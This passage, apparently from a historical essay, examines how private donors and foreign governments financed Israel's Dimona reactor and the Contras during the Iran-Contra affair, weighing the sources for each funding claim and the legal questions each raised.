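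A later episode suggests that Loomis's public office came to matter more than his fortune. Alvarez had proposed that controllers on the ground use radar and radio to guide pilots down in bad weather. The Army, the Navy and the Royal Air Force each replied that their pilots would never obey someone sitting in comfort on the ground. Loomis ordered ten sets anyway, with federal research money. After successful tests at Washington's airport, the services rushed to order several hundred. Senior officers met at the Pentagon and divided up the first ten, after which Loomis pointed out that those sets belonged to the NDRC.

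Here an official used public funds to override the stated wishes of the armed forces. Bush had wanted civilian researchers to have this power. According to Wikipedia, he planned to build working models of weapons the services had refused and dare them to ignore the results, and he later said that Congress had understood and supported the principle.

The objection is therefore strongest for 1940, when a small group of friends and colleagues chose the technology, the site and the first projects before Congress had voted any money specifically for them. From mid-1941, Loomis's authority depended on an agency whose budget Congress could cut.

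## Who paid for Israel's Dimona reactor

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, wanted private money for a nuclear reactor near the desert town of Dimona, partly to keep the subject out of budget hearings in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The reactor makes plutonium, which can be used in nuclear bombs. Israel neither confirms nor denies having such weapons. Shimon Peres, who ran the project, said that donors, not the government budget, had paid for it. Others have argued that West Germany paid for most of it. The evidence does not fully support either claim, and the Israeli state probably paid a large share.

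### A reactor agreed in secret

In 1955 Ben-Gurion asked Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defense ministry, to find out whether and how Israel could build facilities to make nuclear explosives. Peres looked for a foreign government that would supply as much as possible, according to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr 2015), a collection of declassified American documents. France agreed in 1956 to sell a small research reactor. That autumn Israel joined France and Britain in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against all three. France then became willing to sell far more, and in October 1957 Peres signed an agreement for a large reactor designed to produce plutonium (Cohen and Burr give the date as October 3 in one passage and October 30 in another).

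The agreement provided for a 24-megawatt reactor. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its cooling system could handle three times that power, and the two governments never put on paper the part of the deal covering a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Construction began around the start of 1958. Hans Rühle, who headed policy planning at the German defense ministry in the 1980s, writes in *How Germany financed Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2015) that the reactor was ready by 1964 and the reprocessing plant a year later.

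Peres involved few people in the project. Ernst Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, had little part in the negotiations, partly because he had a reputation for talking too freely. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later complained that Peres had set up the project's security unit without telling him.

The finance ministry did know about Dimona. Addy Cohen, who ran its foreign aid office, recalled that senior officials had discussed the reactor at a meeting under the finance minister, Levi Eshkol. Cohen's job included dealing with the American embassy about US aid to Israel, and he hid the reactor from the embassy. When the US ambassador asked about the building site during a helicopter tour in September 1960, Cohen told him it was a textile plant.

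It is less clear what the cabinet knew at the start, but ministers were arguing about the project by the early 1960s. Rabinowitz, in *The Secret Handwritten Memos behind Israel’s Nuclear Project*, counts Peres and Moshe Dayan among its supporters and Yigal Allon among those who doubted Israel could afford it. Ben-Gurion acknowledged the reactor to the Knesset on December 21, 1960, and said it was "exclusively for peaceful purposes." Cohen and Burr name no Knesset member outside the government who knew about it before then.

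### Feinberg's donors

Ben-Gurion had two reasons to avoid paying for Dimona through the normal budget. Rotenberg's *Man in the Middle* (2021), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, says he and Peres feared that budget hearings would start a public argument over nuclear policy. They could perhaps have hidden the money inside the defense budget, but the army was struggling to equip itself against Israel's Arab neighbors. Ben-Gurion worried that the generals would turn against the project if he took money from them, according to *The Secret History of How Israel Built Nuclear Weapons* (The National Interest, 2019).

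On October 31, 1958, he called Abraham Feinberg, an American who had made a fortune in hosiery. Feinberg had helped rescue Harry Truman's 1948 election campaign by pledging $100,000, and he now headed Israel Bonds, which raised money for Israel abroad. Rotenberg writes that over the next two years Feinberg helped collect $40 million from 25 to 30 Jewish millionaires. The Israeli journalist Michael Karpin gives almost the same figures in his book *The Bomb in the Basement*. Perkovich (2006), in *The Sampson Option*, a review of the book, quotes Karpin's count of "some twenty-five millionaires" and says Karpin calls the donors "consecrators" because Ben-Gurion regarded the project as holy.

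The evidence for these totals is thin. Feinberg kept no diary, left no letters, and gave only two long interviews about his work for Israel. He made his most direct statement on record to the American journalist Seymour Hersh for the 1991 book *The Samson Option*. Peres "came to me often for money," he said, and he helped when Peres gave him the assignment. In the remark as Rotenberg quotes it, Feinberg gave no total and named no other donor. Peres claimed to have raised more than $40 million. If Karpin's figure goes back to Peres, the two figures come from one source, and Peres had an interest in making the donors' share look large. Still, Peres and Feinberg both described the fundraising, so the donations were probably real even if the sum is uncertain.

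Peres's larger claim, that "not one penny came from the government budget," is harder to accept. He also said that the donations had covered half the cost of the reactor, which doesn't explain who paid for the other half, the reprocessing plant or the rest of the complex. When Ben-Gurion called Feinberg, the French agreement was a year old and construction had probably begun, so someone was already paying. Peres's own salary also presumably came from the defense ministry.

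An article on the Greek news site Proto Thema argues that Ben-Gurion would probably not have made the French deal without being sure Feinberg could raise the millions. That would make the donors essential to the project. But the two men would have to have reached an understanding before October 1957, and the call Rotenberg describes came a year later. Ben-Gurion may well have counted on rich sympathizers in general, since Feinberg had been raising money and smuggling weapons for the Jewish side in Palestine before Israel existed.

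American law did little to stop Feinberg. Rotenberg finds no statute in force in 1958 that barred a private citizen from helping another country obtain a reactor. The Foreign Agents Registration Act required people who worked for foreign governments to register. Feinberg never registered. Rotenberg thinks Feinberg risked prosecution for everything he did on Israel's behalf, but no one prosecuted him or asked him to register.

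Nothing suggests that the donors had any say over the reactor, but Feinberg, who had helped pay for it, took part in the diplomacy that protected it. In August 1960 he brought together a group that pledged $500,000 to John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. Ben-Gurion had been putting off a visit to Dimona by American scientists, and in March 1961 Feinberg and a Kennedy aide, Mike Feldman, brought him the president's request to allow it. According to Ben-Gurion's diary, they persuaded him that a meeting with Kennedy would save the program. He agreed to the inspection and met Kennedy in New York on May 30, 1961.

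### The West German loans

West Germany's loans to Israel are better documented than Feinberg's donations, but their connection to the reactor is no better documented. On March 14, 1960, Ben-Gurion and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, talked for two hours at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. JTA's *Ben Gurion and Dr Adenauer Meet Pledge Mutual Cooperation* reported that they afterward read press statements promising cooperation. They had privately agreed that West Germany would lend Israel $500 million (about 2 billion marks at the time) over ten years to develop the Negev, the desert where Dimona lies. The German government code-named the loans Aktion Geschäftsfreund, or Operation Business Partner.

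In March 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the West German loans had secretly financed much of the Dimona project. Daily Sabah's summary of the findings, *Germany 'secretly financed' Israel’s Dimona nuclear project* (2026), says that West Germany paid 140 to 160 million marks a year from 1961 to 1973, nearly 2 billion in total, and that a 1989 repayment agreement made the loans close to a gift. Rühle had reached a similar conclusion about the financing in 2015, calling it almost absolutely certain.

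Rühle's evidence is mostly that the two governments handled the money oddly. The German state development bank, the Kreditanstalt für Wiederaufbau (KfW), managed the loans. He quotes a senior German official who said that, unlike with other borrowers, the bank never checked what Israel did with the money. The paperwork mentioned a "textile factory" and a "nuclear-powered desalination plant," and Rühle says neither project was carried out. Israeli officials gave similar explanations for the construction at Dimona. Rühle also cites Ben-Gurion's warning to newspaper editors in March 1963 that a confrontation with Adenauer's government could upset the development of an Israeli deterrent.

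Some of this evidence has other possible explanations, which weaken it. Cohen and Burr report that there was a real textile plant near Dimona, so a shared reference to textiles could come from an ordinary development project in the same district. Addy Cohen told them that he thought of the textile story on the spot when the ambassador surprised him. However, an embassy telegram from December 1960 quotes him as saying "that was our story at the time," which sounds more like a prepared line. West Germany was also helping Israel with conventional arms, including money for submarines, and this could explain Ben-Gurion's warning.

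The timing counts against the strongest version of the claim. West Germany made its first transfer in December 1961, nearly four years after construction began, so it cannot have paid the early bills directly. At the rate Haaretz gives, Israel would have received very roughly $105 million to $160 million by the end of 1964, when the reactor was ready. About two-thirds of the total would have arrived later and could have helped to run the complex or pay off debts, so the total of 2 billion marks is weak evidence of who paid to build the reactor.

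The loans could still have helped fund Dimona before they arrived, because a finance ministry that expects $50 million a year can spend other money sooner. Israel did press Bonn to start earlier than the Germans had planned. The loans could also have freed up money for the reactor. If they paid for roads in the Negev, Israel could spend on Dimona what it would have spent on the roads, even if no German marks went to the reactor. But the same is true of every loan and gift that Israel received in those years, including American food aid. Showing that Germany financed the bomb in a stronger sense would require evidence that German leaders knew of the purpose and meant to support it.

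There are only hints that Germany helped pay for the reactor. According to The National Interest's *Did Germany Secretly Fund Israel's Nuclear Weapons?*, the former defense minister Franz Josef Strauss claimed that Ben-Gurion had discussed the nuclear program at a meeting in Paris in 1961. Peres denied in 2015 that any of the money was German. Rühle dismissed the denial because Israeli officials were still bound to secrecy. That objection is fair, but it leaves the question open. KfW has refused to release its files, and France has not published its bills. Daily Sabah's summary says that no official transcript of the Waldorf talk exists, but Jelinek and Blasius (1997) published records of the conversation in *Ben Gurion und Adenauer im Waldorf Astoria*.

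The arrangement reportedly bypassed the Israeli cabinet and the West German parliament, the Bundestag. Adenauer and Ben-Gurion signed no treaty, so Adenauer did not need approval from the Bundestag or his own cabinet. His economy and finance ministers approved the payments. The foreign minister reportedly knew nothing, although Rühle names a senior foreign ministry official as one of the negotiators.

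The loans still came out of Germany's budget, where officials charged them to a line for aid to developing countries. Members of the Bundestag who voted for that line unknowingly voted for the loans. Appropriations for the Manhattan Project were similarly disguised, but congressional leaders knew what they were hiding. For Israel, however, the loans were foreign money that the Knesset had not raised through taxes.

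The Bundestag got no official explanation for decades. Ponton's *Operation Geschäftsfreund* cites a written reply from 2012 in which the government acknowledged the secret credit line and described it as support for infrastructure. The article is a polemic that drifts into theories about Kennedy's assassination, so its wider claims need better evidence than it gives.

### What Israel paid itself

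Nobody has published a full account of what Dimona cost. Perkovich, drawing on Karpin, writes that Israel's leaders neither added up the costs nor seriously debated them. Estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Amount | What it seems to cover | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US embassy in Tel Aviv, December 1960 | $17.8 million in foreign currency, plus 29.2 million in local costs | The project | Cohen and Burr |
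| Christian Herter, US secretary of state, December 1960 | $40–80 million | The reactor | Cohen and Burr |
| President Eisenhower, December 1960 | $100–200 million | The project | Cohen and Burr |
| Shimon Peres | About $80 million, if $40 million was half | The reactor | Rühle |
| The National Interest, 2019 | At least $80–100 million | Payments to France | The National Interest |
| Note attributed to Pinchas Sapir, undated | $340 million | Dimona, without further detail | Rabinowitz |

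The highest cost figure, $340 million, comes from a handwritten note to the minister Yisrael Galili. Its presumed writer, Finance Minister Pinchas Sapir, asked whether he and his colleagues would have "voted for Dimona" if they had foreseen that price. If the note is genuine, ministers did vote on the project at some point, expecting it to cost much less. Donations of $40 million would have covered about 12 percent of the $340 million.

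The note may not be genuine. An undisclosed source gave the Israeli historian Adam Raz an envelope of papers, most of them unsigned and many undated. Sapir's daughter says the handwriting on the note is her father's, and other notes in the collection seem to match the handwriting of other ministers. Rabinowitz treats the papers as useful supporting evidence but would not base a conclusion on them alone. The editors of the Wilson Center archive, which put the papers online, are more cautious and advise readers to treat them as unauthenticated and interpret them skeptically (*Undated, unsigned handwritten note, presumably from Minister Yigal Allon*).

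Other evidence suggests that the state was paying. In December 1960 American officials asked Addy Cohen, a finance ministry official, about a newspaper report that the project had cost 250 million Israeli pounds. He replied that Israel had not "spent that much yet." If donors had covered everything, he could have said so, though he may have had orders not to mention them. Rotenberg, who takes the donations seriously, calls Peres's "not one penny" claim an exaggeration and writes that the government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the program in the following years.

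### Washington looks for the money

American officials first heard about the reactor in late July 1960, when an employee of an American company mentioned it to diplomats in Tel Aviv. They were slow to follow up, and the U.S. government was not sure what Israel was building until December. The cost then became an important clue, because Israel seemed too poor to pay for such a plant.

At a National Security Council meeting on December 8, Fred Scribner of the US Treasury suggested that much of the money might have come from American Jewish charities. Gifts to these charities were tax-deductible, and Scribner said that some charitable money had ended up in Israeli government operations before. No published record shows whether Feinberg's donors claimed such deductions, but if they did, the United States lost tax revenue on gifts to a reactor that its policy opposed.

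Eight days later Herter asked the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, who had paid. Couve replied that he "assumed the money came from US." Herter took this to mean diverted government aid or private American money. On December 19 he told Eisenhower it was "clear" that Israel had diverted private and public American aid to build the plant. John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought so too. But Eisenhower said that nobody knew where Israel had obtained the funds.

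Eisenhower's caution fits the evidence better than Herter's confidence. The documents that Cohen and Burr describe do not show any aid payment going to Dimona. Herter may have based his confidence on little more than Couve's assumption and the earlier trouble with charities, although parts of the record are still classified. West German loans cannot have been the missing money, because the first transfer was still a year away.

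If Israel had diverted the aid, money Congress voted for food or development would have unknowingly helped pay for a reactor. Officials considered cutting off aid but apparently never did. The administration had only weeks left in office and was also dealing with crises in Laos and Berlin. Israel had strong support inside the United States, and relations had been good. G. Lewis Jones, the State Department official responsible for the Middle East, thought the secrecy "stupid" but worked to calm the other agencies and prevent anyone from stopping aid. He and his colleagues hoped quiet diplomacy would persuade Israel to admit American scientists and international inspectors.

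The administration could not even delay aid consistently. Addy Cohen suspected that Washington was holding back a food aid agreement to show its displeasure. But the Development Loan Fund, a US lending agency, authorized a loan to Israel even though senior officials had agreed to delay it. Jones briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in early January, and influential senators were angry at Israel's evasions, but this did not lead to a cut in aid either.

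The inquiry informed the Knesset more than it informed Congress. McCone tipped off the *New York Times*, and the resulting publicity pushed Ben-Gurion into his statement of December 21, which gave Israeli legislators their first official account of the reactor. Ben-Gurion complained to the US ambassador: "Why in [the] States is everything being told [to] everybody?"

### A start without a budget fight

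Rotenberg calls the donations "critical seed money," which is probably right even if they totaled less than $40 million. Israel owed French suppliers foreign currency while the project was still secret and easy to stop. Cohen and Burr think that American pressure on France and Norway, which supplied the reactor's heavy water, might have ended the project if Washington had found out a year or two earlier. A long budget fight could have exposed it that early.

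Ben-Gurion also used the donors to answer his critics. Rühle writes that in the early 1960s Ben-Gurion assured them that international donors would finance the project outside the regular state budget. The critics had no accounts to check this against, so his assurance could quiet them whether or not it was true. A minister who objected that the reactor took money from schools or tanks first had to show that it used any public money.

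By the time the state's share became hard to ignore, the reactor was already partly built. Stopping it would have wasted what Israel had already spent and embarrassed France. Rotenberg argues that because of the donations, any later debate would start from why national security required funding Dimona without discussion, rather than from whether to fund it. If Sapir wrote the note attributed to him, he was complaining about this when he asked how his colleagues would have voted on the full price, since it was too late for their answer to matter. The White House ballroom later followed a similar course, starting with private gifts and then acquiring a large public cost.

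## Foreign and private money for the Contras

Ronald Reagan's staff turned to donors after losing a budget debate, whereas David Ben-Gurion had done so to avoid one. Between 1982 and 1984 Congress restricted and then cut off military aid to the Contras, who were fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua. By early 1986 Reagan and his national security staff had secretly raised $34 million for them from other countries, according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988), whose joint report first came out in November 1987. American donors and a markup on missiles sold to Iran brought in more. Lawrence Walsh, a prosecutor appointed as independent counsel, traced the money separately, and his totals mostly agree with the committees'.

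### The Boland Amendments

In December 1981 Reagan authorized a covert CIA program to support the Contras, which Congress at first funded. A year later Congress passed the first Boland Amendment, named after Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*, it barred the CIA from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua." The administration accepted this because it claimed to have other aims, although the Contras' only aim was to overthrow the government. In December 1983 Congress capped the year's aid at $24 million. The following spring, news that the CIA had secretly mined Nicaragua's harbors ended any real chance of raising the cap.

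The version Reagan signed on October 12, 1984, was much broader. It covered "funds available to" the CIA, the Defense Department "or any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities." None of that money could support, "directly or indirectly, military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua." Boland told the House that the ban had no exceptions.

Congress relaxed the ban in stages. In August 1985 it approved $27 million in humanitarian aid, which the State Department was to manage. From December 1985 it allowed intelligence sharing and communications equipment, and let the State Department ask other countries for humanitarian aid. In October 1986 it restored military aid as part of a $100 million package.

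The CIA and the Defense Department responded to the 1984 ban by pulling many of their people out of Central America. The National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and military policy, took their place. Reagan told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep the Contras together "body and soul," and McFarlane gave the job to a lieutenant colonel on the NSC staff, Oliver North.

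Officials who defended this arrangement said that the NSC was not an agency "involved in intelligence activities." North's lawyers later argued that the phrase had a technical meaning that excluded the NSC. In *The Operational Conspiracy*, Walsh's Office of Independent Counsel answered that the law creating the CIA had placed it under the NSC's direction, and that Reagan's own executive order made the NSC the highest body guiding foreign intelligence. The office also argued that the ban applied regardless of the NSC's status, because the Defense Department paid North's salary and Boland had told the House that the ban covered salaries. In addition, Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, helped North build an airstrip for the Contras, although the amendment explicitly named the CIA.

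Walsh's reading is more convincing, but the evidence for it is better for the second year of the ban than for the first. In November 1985, as House and Senate negotiators worked on the next version of the ban, Senator Patrick Leahy mentioned North and asked whether the language would stop the NSC from soliciting money. Representative Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said yes. The 1984 debates had not dealt with the NSC specifically, so a court applying that year's version would have had to rely on its general wording and on Boland's assurances.

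McFarlane believed that the amendment covered the NSC, but his successor, John Poindexter, disagreed. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair found that neither man had asked for a legal opinion, perhaps because an opinion that the amendment did cover the NSC would have ended the program.

Officials also relied on a second gap in the ban, which concerned the source of the money. The ban applied to funds available to the US government, and several witnesses told the committees that gifts from a foreign king or an American widow did not count as such funds.

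### Money from other governments

McFarlane had started looking for outside money months before the cut-off. By May 1984 the Saudi ambassador, Prince Bandar, had agreed to give the Contras $1 million a month, and McFarlane had North arrange a secret bank account for the payments.

On June 25 Reagan's senior advisers met to discuss whether they could ask other countries to help. George Shultz, the secretary of state, warned that this might be an "impeachable offense." McFarlane did not mention that the Saudis had already agreed to pay, and told the group not to approach anyone until the attorney general had given an opinion.

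CIA Director William Casey went to see Attorney General William French Smith the next day. The committees found that Casey asked only whether the United States could urge Nicaragua's neighbors to help. Nobody asked Smith whether American officials could control any money those countries gave. According to the Office of Independent Counsel, Smith thought it permissible to talk to other countries about helping as long as they spent their own money and the United States did not repay them.

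In February 1985 the Saudis promised another $24 million, bringing their total to $32 million. Reagan told Shultz about the meeting at which the Saudi head of state made the pledge, but did not mention the pledge. The money went to the account of Adolfo Calero, the political leader of one of the main Contra groups.

Taiwan gave less, and its money went to a Swiss bank account that belonged to a group of companies working for North, not to an account Calero controlled. In August 1985 North asked a colleague on the NSC staff to arrange a meeting with a Taiwanese official. After Taiwan agreed to give $1 million, North's courier, Robert Owen, delivered an envelope containing the account number. The money arrived on September 20, and a second $1 million followed in February 1986.

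Honduras contributed territory instead of cash, hosting most of the Contras' camps. In February 1985 Reagan approved a plan to speed up American aid to Honduras if it kept the camps open and let weapons through. In April he telephoned President Roberto Suazo and asked him to release a shipment of ammunition. Suazo reminded him that a Honduran delegation would soon be in Washington to discuss a $15 million aid package. A foreign government's help could therefore cost American taxpayers money even when no budget listed it as aid to the Contras.

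Brunei's gift started as a lawful request under the December 1985 amendment. Shultz ruled out countries that received American aid, and Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary for the region, considered the rest and settled on Brunei, a small oil-rich sultanate on Borneo. On August 9, 1986, he met one of its officials in London under the name "Mr. Kenilworth" and obtained $10 million for humanitarian purposes. Abrams gave the official a Swiss account number that North had supplied. North had told him that the account belonged to the Contras, but it was used to pay for weapons.

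Brunei's $10 million never reached the intended account, because North or his secretary had transposed two digits of the account number. It went to a Swiss shipping businessman, who put it in a certificate of deposit at another bank. For months nobody in Washington knew where it was. A Swiss magistrate froze the certificate in May 1987, and Brunei eventually recovered the money.

### Private donors

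Carl Channell, an experienced fundraiser for conservative causes, ran a tax-exempt foundation called the National Endowment for the Preservation of Liberty. In 1985 he began working with Richard Miller, a public relations consultant with close ties to the White House. They invited rich sympathizers to White House briefings where North described the war. Channell then usually asked them for money at the Hay-Adams Hotel, across Lafayette Park.

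North said his superiors had told him he could not solicit donations himself, but he told donors what the Contras needed and what it cost. In August 1985, for example, he and Channell told Ellen Garwood about a $75,000 light aircraft, and she gave Channell a check for that amount. The most generous donors were photographed with Reagan in the Oval Office.

The foundation took in $6.32 million for the Contras in 1985 and 1986, but only $3.31 million went to them or to related projects, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Private Fundraising*. About $1.7 million of that reached the Swiss accounts and $1.1 million reached Calero. Much of the rest of the foundation's money went to salaries, commissions and expenses. Miller, his partner and their firm received about $1.7 million, and two former Reagan campaign workers, whom Channell and Miller had hired to help them reach the president,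 received $662,000. Miller also estimated that he had spent more than $270,000 on an Iranian con man who posed as a Saudi prince and promised to donate $14 million.

The congressional committees estimated that less, $2.7 million, reached the Contras, apparently because they counted only money that went to Calero or the Swiss accounts. By either figure, the Contras received about half the money or less.

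Channell told donors that their gifts were tax-deductible. If they claimed the deduction, the Treasury lost revenue because of gifts for weapons that Congress had refused to buy. American officials had worried about a similar loss in 1960, when they suspected that charitable gifts were paying for Dimona.

### From Calero's account to the Enterprise

At first Calero decided how to spend most of the Saudi money. He bought weapons from Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general whom North had recruited on Casey's recommendation, and Secord's business partner, Albert Hakim. Between December 1984 and July 1985 the Contras paid the two men's companies about $11.3 million. But other arms dealers were competing for Calero's business, and by May 1985 North thought he was losing control of the purchases.

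On June 28, 1985, North met Calero, Secord and the Contras' military commander in Miami and told them he would stop sending Calero cash. Donors would pay Secord and Hakim's companies instead, and Secord would buy and deliver the weapons. This network became known as the Enterprise. Its main new account, Lake Resources, mixed money from every source.

The Enterprise soon had aircraft, a ship, an airstrip in Costa Rica and more than 20 full-time employees. North approved the larger purchases, including a $250,000 aircraft in August 1986, and often gave orders for individual flights. In April 1986 he took over a plane that the State Department was using for humanitarian supplies and had its crew drop weapons to the Contras. He chose the supplier, set the tasks and could direct the spending, so the Enterprise was state-directed even though private citizens owned it.

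North had much less control over the profits. *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, another chapter of Walsh's report, describes how Secord and Hakim hid these profits from the Contras. They bought most of the weapons from a Portuguese dealer called Defex. In July 1985 their Swiss money manager set up a Liberian shell company, also called Defex, and paid their markup into it. Anyone who checked the books would think the money had gone to the Portuguese supplier.

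The commissions came to about 38 percent of the cost of the weapons. When asked whether he simply negotiated with himself over his share, Hakim said yes. North testified that he did not know how the two men had spent the money. Secrecy had kept both him and Congress from checking the accounts. Walsh concluded in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (1993) that the "off-the-books nature" of the operations had given lower-level staff the opportunity to commit "money crimes."

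North testified that Casey wanted the Enterprise to be a permanent, self-financing organization overseas that could carry out covert operations beyond Nicaragua whenever the government needed them. Casey had died before this testimony, so nobody could question him about it. But the Enterprise did spend almost $1 million on other covert projects that North sponsored.

Private money was already paying for another operation, which went against the U.S. government's policy of refusing to pay ransom for its citizens. In 1985 the Texas businessman Ross Perot supplied $200,000 in cash for an attempt to buy the release of two of the several Americans whom militants were holding hostage in Lebanon, and was expected to provide $2 million more. North told McFarlane in a memo that travel and other costs were coming from funds normally meant for the Contras. McFarlane approved the plan and later said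 he had not read the memo carefully enough. Neither this attempt nor a second one in 1986 freed anyone.

### The surplus from Iran

The Enterprise earned most of its money by selling American missiles to Iran. Reagan hoped the sales would free the hostages, and in January 1986 he authorized sales directly from US stocks. Iran's middlemen paid the Enterprise in advance. The Enterprise paid the CIA, which bought the missiles from the Defense Department at cost.

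North negotiated the price the middlemen paid, and he misled the CIA and the Defense Department about how high it was. In the first sale, of 1,000 anti-tank missiles, the broker paid $10,000 per missile, of which the Defense Department received $3,700. After about $716,000 in transport costs, the Enterprise had $5.6 million left over. On a later order for missile parts, North multiplied the government's price by 3.7.

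The government owned the missiles, so Walsh and the congressional majority both concluded that the surplus belonged to the United States. Some of it went to the Contras, and this became known as the diversion.

| | *The Enterprise and Its Finances* | Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair |
|---|---|---|
| Total income of the Enterprise | $47.6 million | Nearly $48 million |
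| Spent on the Contras, from all sources | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Surplus from the 1986 arms sales | About $16 million | $16.1 million |
| Part of that surplus spent on the Contras | $3.6 million provable, probably at least $1.1 million more | About $3.8 million |
| Left in Switzerland at the end | $7.8 million | $7.8 million |

Walsh's investigators could not follow individual dollars through the mixed accounts, so they calculated the diversion by subtraction. After the first direct missile sale to Iran in February 1986, the Enterprise spent at least $6.7 million on the Contras. Donors had given $3.1 million for that purpose, so the other $3.6 million must have come from the missile sales. Counting the whole surplus from the sales as aid to the Contras overstates the diversion at least threefold. The Saudis gave the Contras about nine times as much as the provable diversion.

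That figure excludes an earlier windfall. In November 1985 Israel paid the Enterprise $1 million to fly several loads of missiles to Iran. Only one flight took place, costing $127,700, and North told Secord to keep the rest of the money.

### Whose money, and whose war

The majority on the congressional committees accepted that a president may urge other countries to give money directly to a cause he supports. But it held that officials had violated the Constitution by taking control of the money and spending it on a program of their own. The framers had separated control of public money from command of the military so that a president could not both take the country into a war and pay for it. If gifts could replace appropriations, the majority wrote, a president who lost a vote could raise money elsewhere for armies, weapons or even domestic programs.

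Secord and Hakim owned the Enterprise, so the majority also had to show that it was really part of the government. They used the test from *Motor Coach Industries v. Dole*, a 1984 federal appeals case, which looks at a body's purpose, who created it, who runs it and benefits from it, how far officials control its spending, and where its money comes from. Most of these factors suggested that the Enterprise was part of the government. North had asked for the company, found nearly all its income and told it what to buy. The owners' large private profits suggested otherwise, but taking too much money does not stop someone from being an agent. In the majority's view, the gifts were public money that officials should have deposited in the Treasury, and using them was augmentation on a large scale.

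Eight Republicans, including Representative Dick Cheney, signed a minority report. They argued that the Constitution gives the president foreign policy powers that Congress cannot take away by refusing money. They cited 118 occasions when presidents had used force without authorization from Congress, and the secret agents presidents had employed since George Washington. They also cited Benjamin Franklin and Robert Morris's decision in 1776 to keep a French offer of credit secret from the Continental Congress. They relied too on an old phrase, adopted by the Supreme Court, that called the president the nation's "sole organ" in foreign affairs. They concluded that Congress could not restrict what a president says to other governments, and so could not stop him from asking them to help the Contras.

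The two sides were closer on this point than their language suggests, since the majority also thought that the Constitution let a president ask. The minority's examples do less to justify what followed, because Washington paid his agents from a fund that Congress had voted for the purpose, and Franklin and Morris acted before the Constitution existed. A right to talk to the Saudis does not obviously include a right to run an air force with their money. The majority quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in the 1952 steel seizure case that a president who defies Congress acts with his power "at its lowest ebb." The minority accepted this framework but replied that even then Congress could not interfere with some core presidential powers.

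The majority's position also has a weakness, because the Appropriations Clause covers money drawn from the Treasury and the gifts never entered it. The majority's argument therefore depends on treating the Enterprise as the government, and it is much stronger for the period after the Miami meeting than for the period before. Almost all the Saudi money, the largest single gift, went to accounts that the Contras controlled. The majority itself accepts that the Constitution permits a president to encourage such payments. The Boland Amendment may still have prohibited the request. The State Department official then responsible for the region had told Congress that the law ruled out soliciting other countries and that the administration was not doing so.

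The majority's case is strongest on the diversion, because the Iranian money was public and Congress had forbidden officials to spend public money on the Contras' war. The minority called the ownership of the money legally doubtful and saw respectable arguments on both sides. But the memorandum that Reagan approved in January 1986 described the seller's representative as an agent of the CIA, and an agent who collects payment for someone else's property does not come to own the payment. North testified that the whole sum would have gone to the Treasury if his superiors had wanted it to.

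### How the scheme came out

Congress asked early about North's work for the Contras and believed the answers. In August 1985 newspapers reported that he was advising the Contras and raising money for them. McFarlane found memos in the NSC's files that supported the reports, decided not to show them to Congress, and denied the reports in letters to two committee chairmen. When Hamilton questioned him in person, McFarlane repeated the denial. "I for one am willing to take you at your word," Hamilton said, and his committee dropped the matter. In the summer of 1986 members of the same committee questioned North, who also lied.

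The secret began to come out on October 5, 1986, when Nicaraguan forces shot down one of the Enterprise's planes and captured an American crew member, Eugene Hasenfus, who told them that he worked for the CIA. Administration officials denied any connection with the flight. On November 3 a Beirut weekly revealed the arms sales to Iran. Reagan then authorized Attorney General Edwin Meese to establish the facts, and North and Poindexter began destroying documents. North failed to shred a memo about the diversion, and one of Meese's assistants found it on November 22. Meese announced the diversion three days later.

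The financing might have exposed the operation even without the memo, because it left unpaid creditors with a reason to talk. An agency that spends appropriated money does not usually have such creditors. In June 1986 the Iranians obtained an American price list and saw how much they were overpaying. They refused to pay in full for the missile parts, and their broker could not repay the Saudi financier Adnan Khashoggi, who had raised $15 million in loans for the deal. Khashoggi told an associate of Casey's that his Canadian investors might sue. He later called this a ploy to get his money back, and one of the investors said he had made no such threat. By October 22 the associate had warned CIA officers that the profits might have gone to the Contras.

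Auditors played no part in the discovery. Investigators eventually reconstructed the accounts, but they needed subpoenas, grants of immunity and help from the Swiss, who froze the money at the request of the United States.

### The prosecutions

On April 29, 1987, Channell pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States by using a tax-exempt foundation to buy weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Contra Fund-Raiser Agrees to Talk About North Deals* called it the first conviction in the scandal. Miller pleaded guilty to the same offense a week later. Both men named North as a co-conspirator, but a jury later acquitted North of the tax conspiracy.

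Walsh's most important charge, brought in March 1988, accused North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim of conspiring to defraud the United States. He did not charge them with violating the Boland Amendments because those laws contained no criminal penalties. Under a 1924 Supreme Court decision, conspiring to obstruct the lawful work of government by deceit is a crime even if the government loses no money. Walsh argued that the men had obstructed Congress's control of spending and its supervision of covert action by hiding the program. On his theory, the same operation carried out openly would not have been this crime, though it might have broken other laws.

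Reagan's Justice Department took the unusual step of filing a brief on North's side. Judge Gerhard Gesell rejected its arguments and ruled that the indictment described a crime. But Walsh could not try the charge unless the administration declassified a small amount of information, and it refused, although Walsh maintained that the information was no longer really secret. The executive branch, whose conduct was at issue, had in effect decided that the main charge would not go to trial. Walsh had no way to appeal, the Office of Independent Counsel explains, and in January 1989 he dropped the charge against North, along with a related one that the diversion was a theft of government funds.

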